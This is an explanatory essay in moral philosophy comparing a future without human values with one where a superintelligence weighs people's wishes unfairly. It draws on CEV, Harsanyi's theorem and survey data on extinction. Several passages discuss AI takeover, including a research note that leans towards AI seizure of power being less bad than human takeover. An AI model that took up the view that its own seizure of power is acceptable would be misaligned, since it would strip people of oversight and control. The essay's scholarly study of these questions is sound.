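# Is a future without human values better than one that weighs people's wishes unfairly?

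## The two outcomes being compared

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Many writers who expect people to build one also think it would settle, more or less permanently, what becomes of the Earth and everything else within reach. If so, a lot depends on what it aims at. It might aim at nothing any human wants, or at a lopsided combination of what humans want, in which a few people's wishes count for a great deal and everybody else's for very little. The question is which of these two futures is better, and whether it could ever be right to choose the first to avoid the second.

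Hardly anyone would want either outcome if people's wishes could be combined fairly. The choice arises because that may not be possible. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on the combined, idealised wishes of all humanity, and he held that its programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He also asked what the programmers should do if the result was bad. They might keep trying different definitions of what humanity wants until they found one that suited them in particular, which he called gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries. Even after that, he wrote, "it might be better to continue despite cries of gerrymandering" than to let humanity perish.

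The same choice comes up without any idealised wishes. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compared a future in which AI systems seize power for themselves with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize it. In what he labels a rough research note, he leaned towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. A commenter on the LessWrong copy remembered earlier discussions reaching the opposite conclusion. Human influence could also disappear without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could replace human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and states, and so gradually weaken people's hold on all of them. Anyone with limited time or money to spend on preventing these outcomes has a practical reason to ask which is worse.

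### Volitions and weights

Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what a person wants, as distinct from what that person asks for. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B even though his decision was for box A. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because he will find no diamond and wish he had chosen the other box.

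Here the two differ by only one missing fact. *Extrapolated volition* covers larger gaps. It is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, and if he did, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The further an extrapolation goes, the harder it is to explain to the present Fred. Yudkowsky would be much more willing to let very distant extrapolations forbid actions than require them.

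*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is the proposal to extrapolate everyone now living and have a superintelligence act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to end up as raw material for paperclips, but they might never agree about the best toppings. The system should therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Agreement in this sense is more than a headcount. In the 2004 essay a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. (Later in the same essay Yudkowsky demoted these rules to provisional ones, because he wanted humanity's extrapolated wishes to be free to rewrite them.)

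An *aggregation* is any rule that turns many people's volitions into one ranking of outcomes. It is not obvious that a good one exists: Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, asked whether reasonable social choice is possible at all when there may be as many preferences as people. A person's *weight* is how much their volition counts in the aggregation. The simplest case, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, is a weighted vote between two options. Each person *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and casts a vote *v*ᵢ, which is +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The sign of the sum

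*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

decides the matter. Give three voters the weights 3, 1 and 1, and the first wins every time, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. Give them 1.5, 1 and 1, and the other two together still beat the first, so every vote comes out as it would under ordinary majority rule. Uneven weights can amount to a dictatorship or make no difference whatever.

An aggregation that treats people alike satisfies anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if any two people swap votes. The contest between the 60% and the 10% can satisfy anonymity, since strong wishes count for more there no matter who holds them. In an *uneven weighting*, somebody's wishes count for more because of who that person is. People disagree about the standard for judging whether such a weighting is also unfair.

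### Three people and five futures

Suppose humanity consists of three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and a superintelligence could bring about any one of five futures. Each future has a utility for each person, which is a number for how good that future is according to that person's extrapolated volition. The figures are invented.

| Future | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
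| Equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Uneven | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Exclusive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Hostile | 10 | 1 | −20 | −9 |

All the numbers are measured from the *empty outcome*, a future in which no human value is realised. It scores zero for everyone by stipulation, and a person's *zero point* is the level at which another outcome is exactly as good for them as the empty one. In the uneven future, Ada gets most of what she would want, while Ben and Cleo each get something slightly better than the empty outcome. In the exclusive future, Ben and Cleo fare the same as they would in the empty outcome. Cleo's −20 in the hostile future means that she would much prefer the empty outcome, perhaps because Ada's plans require or include Cleo's misery.

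The weights an aggregation gives to people's wishes are different from the utilities people end up with, and equal weights do not guarantee equal utilities. If Ada cared about Ben and Cleo as much as about herself, a system that counted only her wishes might still produce utilities of (6, 6, 6). Equal weights can also lead to a bad outcome. Arbital describes a "selfish bastards" problem in which every living human has the same weight and 90% of them, even after full reflection, want a world where they themselves have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The victims have no weight because nobody has made them yet.

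Suppose the system picks whichever future in the table has the highest weighted sum of utilities, and Ben and Cleo each have a weight of 1. It then ranks the uneven future above the equal one once Ada's weight exceeds 2.5 (at exactly 2.5, both score 27). It also ranks the hostile future above the empty one once her weight exceeds 1.9, because her weighted utility is then large enough to offset Cleo's −20 in the total. A higher ranking from a weighted system is therefore poor evidence that a future is better.

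Sums like these make sense only if utilities can be compared between people. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought they could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The example assumes that he was wrong and that one can compare people's levels (Ada is better off than Ben), their gains and losses (Ada loses 4 and Ben gains 5 in moving from uneven to equal) and their positions above or below zero. The only way to change the numbers while preserving all these comparisons is to multiply every number by the same positive constant, as when converting inches to centimetres.

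Some conclusions need much less. According to the *Pareto principle*, if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better. To apply it one only has to compare each person's lot in one future with the same person's lot in another, so Arrow's doubt does not touch it. The five futures make ten pairs, and the principle ranks half of them:

- Equal, uneven and exclusive are each better than empty.
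- Uneven is better than exclusive, and better than hostile.

The principle doesn't rank the hostile future against the empty one, since Ada and Ben do better in the hostile future and Cleo does far worse. It doesn't rank equal above uneven either, because Ada would lose 4 in the equal future. For similar reasons, it doesn't rank equal against exclusive, or either of them against hostile. A weaker version of the principle applies only where everybody gains, so it ranks only equal and uneven above empty.

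Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* notes that the Pareto criterion is incomplete in this way and also ignores distribution, so a change counts as an improvement even if the only person who gains is a super-billionaire. The step from the empty future to the exclusive one is such a case. Someone who doesn't accept that this step is an improvement can use the weaker version of the criterion instead. But under that version the uneven future is still better than the empty one, so anyone who thinks the empty future is better must either reject the weaker version too or deny that the three utilities contain everything that bears on which future is better.

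### Better, permissible, announced in advance

People who disagree about the uneven and empty futures are sometimes answering different questions. Some are asking which world is better, and others are asking what a person may bring about. Social choice theorists who rank whole worlds keep these questions separate. Yudkowsky's rules for programmers show that the answers can differ. A programmer who sees a running CEV heading somewhere bad must not adjust it, even to improve the result, because that would be taking over the world. She may switch it off, though: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Similarly, someone could think (10, 1, 1) is better than (0, 0, 0) and still think that nobody has the right to impose it on Ben and Cleo.

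When Yudkowsky lets the programmers switch off the machine, he supposes that humanity is then no worse off than before and can try something else. Switching it off leads to the empty outcome only if something worse follows, such as a machine from a careless rival project. In 2004 he thought that quite likely, given enough time. The comparison between the uneven and empty outcomes concerns the hard case, in which refusing one outcome means getting the other.

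What policy to announce in advance is a separate question. Suppose Ada runs the project, needs Ben's help, and can offer either the equal future or the uneven one. If she knows Ben will accept anything above zero, she has no selfish reason to offer him more than 1. If she believes he would reject (10, 1, 1) and leave all three with nothing, the equal future is the best she can get. So Ben may have good reason to say he would refuse the uneven future, even if he thinks it clearly better than the empty one.

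Arbital's remedy for the selfish bastards problem gives the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote, through their own extrapolated volitions, on whether to run everyone's CEV. Before the vote, the procedure removes any strategic thought about whether a no would lead to something better, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they vote no, the system tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the second vote is also no, the system shuts down.

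### What an empty future might contain

In the simplest version of a future without human values, humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, so there are no minds at all. Writers more often imagine a universe filled with something pointless. Yudkowsky's examples in 2004 included paperclips and tiny smiley faces, the latter made by an AI trained to make humans smile. "Paperclips" has since become a general term. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, uses it for whatever results when extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal drives the universe in a direction that is effectively random from a human point of view. Other futures contain minds, perhaps a great many, whose values are not human.

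Ada, Ben and Cleo score zero in all of these futures. Some of the futures could still be better than others, because the lives of non-human minds might matter too, and the table doesn't include them.

A future can contain humans and still lack human values. Yudkowsky counts as lost the future in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, where robots keep people alive and free of pain but care nothing for their liberty. He has also claimed, in a line Carlsmith quotes, that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Carlsmith worries that the argument for this proves too much, because humans' values also differ from one another. He reports that some of his friends would be content with experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated for ever, and both are among Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. If small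 differences in values are enough to ruin everything, then most humans may be paperclippers relative to each other, and a future shaped only by Ada's values would be as worthless to Ben as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would create a much better future than a paperclipper would.

Davidson instead questions how empty a future under AI control would be. He expects that AIs which seized power would mostly pursue goals humans could recognise and broadly approve of, though he concedes that systems trained largely on automated tasks might use the future for something nearly worthless. A human who seized power, however, might act out of sadism or revenge. His lean towards AI takeover therefore comes from comparing a future that has a fair amount of human value with one that could turn out like the hostile row of the table, rather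 than from preferring (0, 0, 0) to (10, 1, 1).

### Four positions

One position puts the survival of human values first. It holds that a future that weighs people's wishes unfairly is better than one without human values, because at least some of what people care about exists in it. On the strictest version, this is true even if only some people's wishes count. An egalitarian or a defender of fairness can reply that nobody in a future without human values is worse off or counts for less than anybody else, and can treat that as a reason to prefer it. Others accept unfair weightings but reject hostile ones, which they consider worse than nothing. According to Arbital, if the people who built the system would regret having built it, "fairness doesn't oblige us to run it". Still others would refuse the unfair future to deter anyone from offering it, whether or not they think it is better than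 nothing.

Only the survival and egalitarian positions directly disagree about whether (10, 1, 1) is better than (0, 0, 0). One person could consistently hold that an uneven future is better than an empty one, that an empty future is better than a hostile one, and that Ben should tell Ada now that he will refuse both.

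## What makes a weighting of volitions unfair

The weighted sum is the simplest way to combine people's wishes, and the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that it is the only acceptable way. If he was right, designing a way to combine wishes only requires choosing the weights. But his argument doesn't show how to choose them, and even "everyone gets the same weight" has no clear meaning until somebody decides what units to measure each person's utility in.

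### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning prospects in which chance decides the outcome, such as even odds of the uneven future and the empty one. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries consistently. More exactly, one can give every outcome a number, that person's utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the average over its outcomes, in proportion to their probabilities).
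- The social ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse overall, is consistent in the same way.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking puts them level too.

It follows that the social value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities, give or take a constant that never affects the ranking:

*W* = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

The example of Ada, Ben and Cleo shows why. Let the empty future have a social value of 0, and let *w*₁ be the social value of a future in which Ada gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. Let *w*₂ and *w*₃ be the same for Ben and Cleo. A one-in-thirty chance of (30, 0, 0), with the empty future otherwise, gives Ada an expected utility of 1 and the others 0. Everyone is indifferent between that lottery and (1, 0, 0) for certain, so the two have the same social value, and (30, 0, 0) must be worth 30*w*₁. By the same reasoning, (0,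 3, 0) is worth 3*w*₂ and (0, 0, 3) is worth 3*w*₃.

Next take a lottery with equal chances of those three futures. Ada can expect 10 from it, and Ben and Cleo can expect 1 each, exactly as in the uneven future. So the uneven future is worth a third of 30*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ + 3*w*₃, which is 10*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃. The same trick works for other numbers. (It assumes that futures like (30, 0, 0) are possible, but general proofs manage without them.)

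The premises don't determine the weights. They allow (1, 1, 1) and (1000, 1, 1), and even (1, 0, 0) or a negative weight for Cleo, which would make her misery count as an improvement. Adding the Pareto principle rules out the last two, because under it a gain for Cleo that leaves nobody worse off is an improvement. The weaker version, which applies only where everybody gains, rules out negative weights but allows zeros. Neither version limits how unequal positive weights can be.

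Some people reject the second premise. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if Ben and Cleo would benefit equally from something only one of them can have, tossing a coin for it scores no higher in an equally weighted sum than handing it to Ben. Many people would call the coin toss fairer.

### Equal weights need a common scale

Choices among lotteries don't show how large a person's utilities are. Suppose Ada is indifferent between the equal future for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the uneven future and a 40% chance of the empty one. If the empty future has a utility of 0, then utilities of 6 for the equal future and 10 for the uneven one fit her indifference, because 60% of 10 is 6. Utilities of 30 and 50 fit it just as well.

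With Ada's original numbers and a weight of 1 for everybody, the equal future scores 18 and the uneven one 12. If a programmer changes her numbers to 30 and 50 but leaves every weight at 1, the equal future scores 42 and the uneven one 52. Keeping her original numbers and giving her a weight of 5 produces the same totals. A programmer could therefore favour Ada heavily while truthfully reporting that everyone's weight was 1.

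The example of the five futures avoided this difficulty by stipulating that one point means the same for each person. Real people's utilities have no such shared unit, so somebody has to supply a common scale. An obvious method is *equal range*, which stretches or shrinks each person's utilities until the gap between their best and worst outcomes is the same as everybody else's. Another is *equal variance*, which equalises how widely each person's utilities spread around their own average. The two can disagree because equal range depends only on the two extremes, while equal variance depends on every outcome. In the following invented case, Ada and Ben have equal weights and face four futures.

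| Future | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both people's utilities have a range of 10, so equal range divides everything by 10, and P wins. Ada's utilities all sit at the extremes, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5. Ben's bunch near the bottom, with a standard deviation of about 4.06. Dividing by the standard deviations instead gives Ben's preferences more weight, and Q wins.

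R and S affect the result although neither could sensibly win. P is better than R for Ben and no worse for Ada, and it is better than S for Ada and no worse for Ben. Without R and S on the list, P and Q tie on either method. So whoever draws up the list of possible futures has some influence over people's effective weights.

A worse problem is that both methods, when applied to the original five futures, rank the hostile future *above* the empty one, although the hostile future scored −9 in the original units. Cleo's −20 gives her such a wide range of utilities that both methods shrink all of them, including the −20. The methods give everyone a similar amount of say, which is different from giving equal importance to what each person stands to lose.

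Yudkowsky's provisional rules also need a scale, because they depend on how strong each wish is. He counts a wish as stronger when "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy" support it, so excitable people might count for more than calm ones. Arbital borrows a different device from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a parliament to weigh rival moral theories. Each participant has a limited amount of influence and can use a large part of it on one decision. A small group that cared intensely about animals could use much of its influence to protect them, and would probably win, since few others would gain much from hurting animals. Everyone starts with the same amount of influence, so nobody needs to compare Ada's enjoyment with Ben's, though the result does depend on the parliament's rules.

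### Whose wishes go into the sum

Even with a common scale, people can disagree about whose wishes to count. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines five people arguing about this. One would give equal weight to every person now alive, and another to every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman thinks people with more influence in the world today should get more weight. An old-fashioned man would include every human who has ever lived, and someone with many children would count the people of future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point, meaning an option people would converge on without consulting one another because it stands out.

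This responds to one of Arbital's reasons for equal weights, that they would keep people from fighting over the AI. The commenter argues that the natural way to prevent fights is to give each person enough influence that they have nothing to gain by breaking away. Equal weights would instead take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter also compares the programmers' position to becoming dictator of the world overnight and trying to be decent about it. The new dictator could divide everything equally or let everyone keep what they have, and people would justifiably object to both.

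Even if a superintelligence made everyone very rich, the weights would still matter, because many people have wishes about what the rest of the world should be like, and satisfying one such wish uses resources that could have gone to another. The commenter accepts that the weights would hardly matter for people's wishes to live happy, normal lives.

If heads of state and heads of companies negotiated the weights, they would probably favour themselves. Their power to get such a deal wouldn't make it fair. The risk of this may even be a reason for everyone else to rally behind a simple rule, because a coalition of people with little power will struggle to hold together if each member first demands their own rule.

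Weighting by contribution has more moral appeal than weighting by influence, since the people who do the work seem to have earned something. In the three-person example, Ada's weight has to be more than 2.5 times Ben's and Cleo's for the uneven future to outrank the equal one. If she did 60% of the work and they did 20% each, her weight would be 3 times theirs and she would get the uneven future. If the split was 50, 25 and 25, her weight would be only twice theirs and the equal future would win. The result therefore depends on how contribution is measured. Arbital, which would use these weights only for the contributors' yes-or-no vote, suggests some mix of what a person achieved, what they could reasonably have been expected to achieve, and what they did as a fraction of what they could have done. These measures can rank people differently. A billionaire who gives a million dollars contributes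 more than a nurse who gives a thousand, but the nurse may have given a far larger share of what she could.

Whether to count the dead is a hard question. I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s, arguably contributed more to the subject than most people now alive, and Arbital concedes that the extrapolated wishes of dead humans are less likely to be alien than those of animals. It leaves the dead out because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that includes everybody in present politics, and because the living could always decide to add the dead later. Also, by the usual estimates, more than a hundred billion people have lived, so if all of them had equal weights, the living would hold less than a tenth of the total.

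Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes, even though they cannot protest any more than the dead can. Its reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems much nastier than ignoring the dead, that they will have to live in the resulting future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons are moral and have nothing to do with who might cause trouble. If such reasons count, it is less obvious that only humans should be included.

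### Animals and minds that don't exist yet

Arbital gives three replies to the proposal to include all mammals. First, mammals may not matter in the way supporters think, and if they do, humans' extrapolated volitions will reflect this and protect them anyway. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes may be horrible. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled over other, suffering animals. Third, people who don't care about animals might refuse to cooperate.

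Arbital acknowledges that the project's contributors could also use the first two replies to exclude the rest of humanity. They could say that if including other people is right, their own extrapolated volitions will include them, and if it isn't, other people's volitions might contain something horrible. Arbital therefore relies on the third reply, that non-human mammals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry at people who try to take over the world.

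The case for counting animals directly starts from this weakness. If a project extrapolated only men, or only its own chief executive, everyone else would depend on how much those people cared about them. Hardly anybody would think that good enough, even though the men or the chief executive might well be kind. Animals would be in the same position under ordinary CEV, with less reason for hope, because humans already cause enormous suffering on factory farms for the sake of taste. The number of suffering minds could also become far larger, since a civilisation that spread wildlife to other planets or ran many conscious simulations could produce them with far fewer resources than it needs to raise human beings. If those minds had weight, their own wish not to suffer would count. This also partly answers the worry about predators' wishes, since the prey would have weight too.

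Counting future minds requires care because the AI's actions determine which ones will exist. If it had to satisfy everyone who would exist *after* its next action, it could create a vast number of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. One way to avoid this is to count only the minds that exist at the time of each decision and add new ones as they come into existence. The minds already counted would then decide whether to create more.

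These arguments are stronger as moral arguments than as practical advice. People who object to counting animals might fight the project or build a rival one, and animals could end up worse off than under ordinary CEV.

### What one would advise a hostile project

Yudkowsky argues for equal weights by asking what a programmer could justify to other people. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks fairness requires that Dennis own the world. Yudkowsky invites everybody else to advise him on whether to listen to Dennis, but he will delete each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Advisers who can't ask for the world themselves have no reason to want Dennis to have it.

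Yudkowsky then supposes that al-Qaeda is building a superintelligence, and that its programmers are competent and sincerely afraid of ruining the future through a mistake they can't see. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless, because he never would. They need advice that both he and they could follow. So they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate the volitions of everyone in the world, since they can't persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky asks what he would want such programmers to do, and takes that advice himself.

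This is a good argument against weights that depend on somebody's name, but it is weaker against general rules. The rule "Weight people by their contribution" names nobody, yet the members of a hostile project might adopt it because they had done all the work and it would favor them.

Yudkowsky gives more arguments against one general rule, weighting people by their wisdom and kindness. He dislikes it because "it smacks of disenfranchisement", and he asks who would do the judging. People who consider themselves wise are a poor choice, and programmers who wrote in their own standard of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. Humanity's extrapolated volitions might choose to give the wise more weight, but that decision would itself need a majority. The wisest people alive also may not be wise enough. The system would then have to extrapolate them further, and it could do the same for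 everyone.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on LessWrong, defends the opposite view and proposes starting with a small group of distinguished people, such as winners of the Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. It argues that scanning seven billion brains might be impossible or hugely disruptive, and that a more uniform group would be likelier to produce a clear answer. The author also expects such people to have better values than average, but admits that a small group could fall under the sway of one person or ideology. The author calls disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" beside the joy and suffering at stake, and adds that the selected group might later extend the system to everyone. The author sees no need to follow rules that al-Qaeda could also follow, because one can simply judge that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and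 that the Nobel laureates would be better.

The two sides disagree mainly about that last step. Anyone confident in their own judgement of character will find Yudkowsky's caution wasteful, but the hostile programmers are confident too. The choice of laureates is also weak. A commenter points out that CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter, and that there is little reason to think great scientists are especially good people. Another suggests a random sample, which would answer the complaint about scanning billions of brains while giving everybody the same chance of inclusion. The practical argument therefore supports using fewer people, but not selecting better ones.

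### Low weight, no weight and weight for malice

A low weight still protects people to some extent. Suppose Ada's weight is 3 and Ben's and Cleo's are 1 each. If a change would benefit Ada by 1 and harm Ben and Cleo by 2 each, the weighted sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the change doesn't happen.

With weights of (1, 0, 0), any gain for Ada justifies any loss to the others. The uneven, exclusive and hostile futures all score 10, so the system has no reason to avoid Cleo's −20. If Ben and Cleo get any equal positive weight, however small, the uneven future scores highest of the three and the hostile future lowest. Excluded people depend on the goodwill of those included, and in this table Ada has no goodwill toward Ben or Cleo.

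Malice is a separate problem that equal weights don't solve. Suppose ninety-nine people would each gain 1 from seeing a hundredth person suffer, and the victim would lose 50. With equal weights, the sum is +49, which favors the suffering. Yudkowsky hopes that hatreds will mostly cancel out, since enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But in this example, the victim's hatred can't cancel that of ninety-nine persecutors.

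*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests counting a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. With this filter, the ninety-nine would lose this one wish but keep their full weight in everything else. Harsanyi also later wanted to keep sadism, envy and malice out of the sum. As worded, the filter catches too much. It could exclude the wish that Steve return what he stole, since that wish is about Steve and he may well not approve of counting it. Yudkowsky would refuse to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, but he wouldn't write a list of rights into the system at the start, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

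Leaving living people out is unfair under most of the rival standards, including equal weight for the living and the rules that add the dead, future people or animals. Weighting by contribution is an exception, because it would leave out a newborn, who has contributed nothing. Under most of the standards it is also unfair to give Ada extra weight merely because she controls the machine, though someone who thinks weight should follow influence could approve of that. There is much less agreement about moderately unequal weights that rest on a general reason. If fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, as the philosopher John Broome holds, then a weight of 3 for Ada is fair if her claim is three times as strong as Ben's and as Cleo's.

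## The case for letting human values survive, even unfairly weighted

Suppose Ada's claim is no stronger than Ben's or Cleo's. Then nothing justifies her extra weight, and the uneven future, (10, 1, 1), is unfair. People who put survival first think it is still better than the empty future.

### Complaints the empty future would not answer

Ben can fairly complain that he gets 1 in the uneven future when he could have had 6, because the system favours Ada for no good reason. But he wants the equal future. The empty one would take away his 1 and give him nothing in exchange. Cleo is in the same position, and Ada would lose 10, so the empty future wouldn't resolve anyone's complaint about the uneven one.

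The uneven future ranks above the empty one under the Pareto principle because it is better for everyone. Thinking about who could complain helps explain why unfairness doesn't change that ranking. Suppose three people's outcomes could be (10, 1, 1), (6, 6, 6) or (0, 0, 0). The two people who get 1 could complain that they would have had 6 under the equal split, but (0, 0, 0) would leave them worse off. The unfairness is therefore a reason to prefer (6, 6, 6) to (10, 1, 1), but not a reason to prefer (0, 0, 0). Egalitarians who see some good in levelling down would dispute this.

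Ben can prefer the uneven future to the empty one even if he knows for certain that he will be Ben. The argument therefore differs from defences of inequality that rely on people not knowing who they will turn out to be, so that everyone has some chance of being Ada.

Ben's utility of 1 already takes into account everything he would care about on reflection, including any insult he feels at being ranked below Ada. If he minded the ranking so much that he would prefer the empty future, his utility would be negative and the example would need different numbers. So someone who objects to the unfairness has to say that it makes the uneven future worse than nothing, even though the people treated unfairly would prefer that future to nothing.

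A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only people who exist whichever future comes about. Ada, Ben and Cleo are alive when someone switches the machine on, so the empty future is worse for them. Someone who would have lived a thousand years later never exists in the empty future, and it is hard to say that this is worse for that person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discusses what he calls the Narrow Telic Principle, under which an outcome can't be better if the people it benefits would have lost nothing by never existing. He thinks the principle is wrong in some cases. Most of us believe that if extra people are going to exist, it would be better if they were the ones with better lives, which conflicts with the principle. Anyone who shares that belief has to count future lives in some other way, and there may be a great many future lives to count.

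### The size of the future

During the Cold War, people debated whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, whether communist rule was better than nuclear war. This is an older version of the choice between a future shaped by the wrong values and no future at all. McMahan (1986) objected that the question is too narrow if it concerns only what would be better for Americans, because a nuclear war would also affect people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, future generations.

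Parfit's best-known argument about extinction, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), depends on those generations. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

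If only deaths mattered, he would be wrong. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the 100% war kills only 80 million more. But if the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, only the 100% war prevents every later generation from living. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite what Bostrom calls a conservative estimate of humanity's potential: at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, or more than a million for every person now alive.

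The argument assumes that extra happy people make the world better and that the survivors recover. The first assumption is not widely shared. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about it, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The second assumption is needed because, if the population stayed 99% smaller forever, the 99% war would also prevent 99% of all future lives, and the first difference would again be 99 times the second.

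Something similar to recovery matters when the loss comes from unfair weights. Suppose the future contains a million groups of three, each like Ada, Ben and Cleo. The equal future has a total utility of 18 million, the uneven one 12 million and the empty one zero. Moving from equal to uneven loses 6 million, and moving from uneven to empty loses 12 million. With only three people, the losses were 6 and 12. A bigger future therefore increases the losses from unfairness and emptiness in the same proportion.

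This changes if people reform the weights early. If the first thousand groups live under the uneven weighting and everyone after them lives under the equal one, the unfairness reduces the total by only 6,000 out of 18 million. So Parfit's claim that the last step is *very much* worse applies here only if humanity can recover from an unfair weighting as it might from a war. Without reform, the last step is still worse in total, but Ben and Cleo each lose 5 from equal to uneven and only 1 more from uneven to empty. Two people in every three therefore lose more from the unfairness than from the last step, although they would still prefer an unfair future to an empty one.

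### What people think about extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and these participants then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

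The researchers randomly assigned their largest sample, 1,251 British adults, to five versions of the question. In the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad. Two other versions were meant to draw attention away from the immediate victims. One was about zebras, and in the other the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", even if it first had to recover from losing 80% of its population.

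The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and good-future versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk (which includes the risk of extinction) as the most important cause. Among people who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
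|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. The increases in the two public samples and among the students were statistically significant, except the American result for sterility, which narrowly missed. The reminder alone roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many participants had been thinking about the people killed and not about later generations. The description of a good future raised the share further.

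That last result supports the survival position less than one might expect. The good future had no wars, no crime and nobody who was depressed or sad, which ruled out terrible lives. A future that mostly serves Ada's wishes might include them. No version had participants compare extinction with an unfair future.

Researchers have since mostly asked simpler questions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report surveys from 2022 to 2024 in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples and a Chinese one, 69%, 66% and 70% of participants respectively said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. In 2019, slightly more Americans (78%) had called extinction bad. Participants in the 2024 survey ranked reducing extinction risk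 behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a repeat of the 80% and 100% comparison.

The survival position depends on people's extrapolated volitions, but a survey records what they think after a few minutes. The reminder was a small step towards extrapolated volitions, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. Participants who did better on a test of whether people check a tempting first answer were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which is weak evidence that more reflection would move people towards Parfit's view.

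### Yudkowsky's three tries

Yudkowsky faced the choice more directly, because he had to say what the programmers of CEV should do if it gave a terrible result. They could try another way of combining people's wishes, but choosing the method would give them power that doesn't show up in the weights. In the earlier example, where Ada and Ben had equal weights, the equal range method led to a future worth 10 to Ada, and the equal variance method led to one worth 0 to her. If Ada can run both and keep the result she prefers, she gets her 10 without changing anyone's weight.

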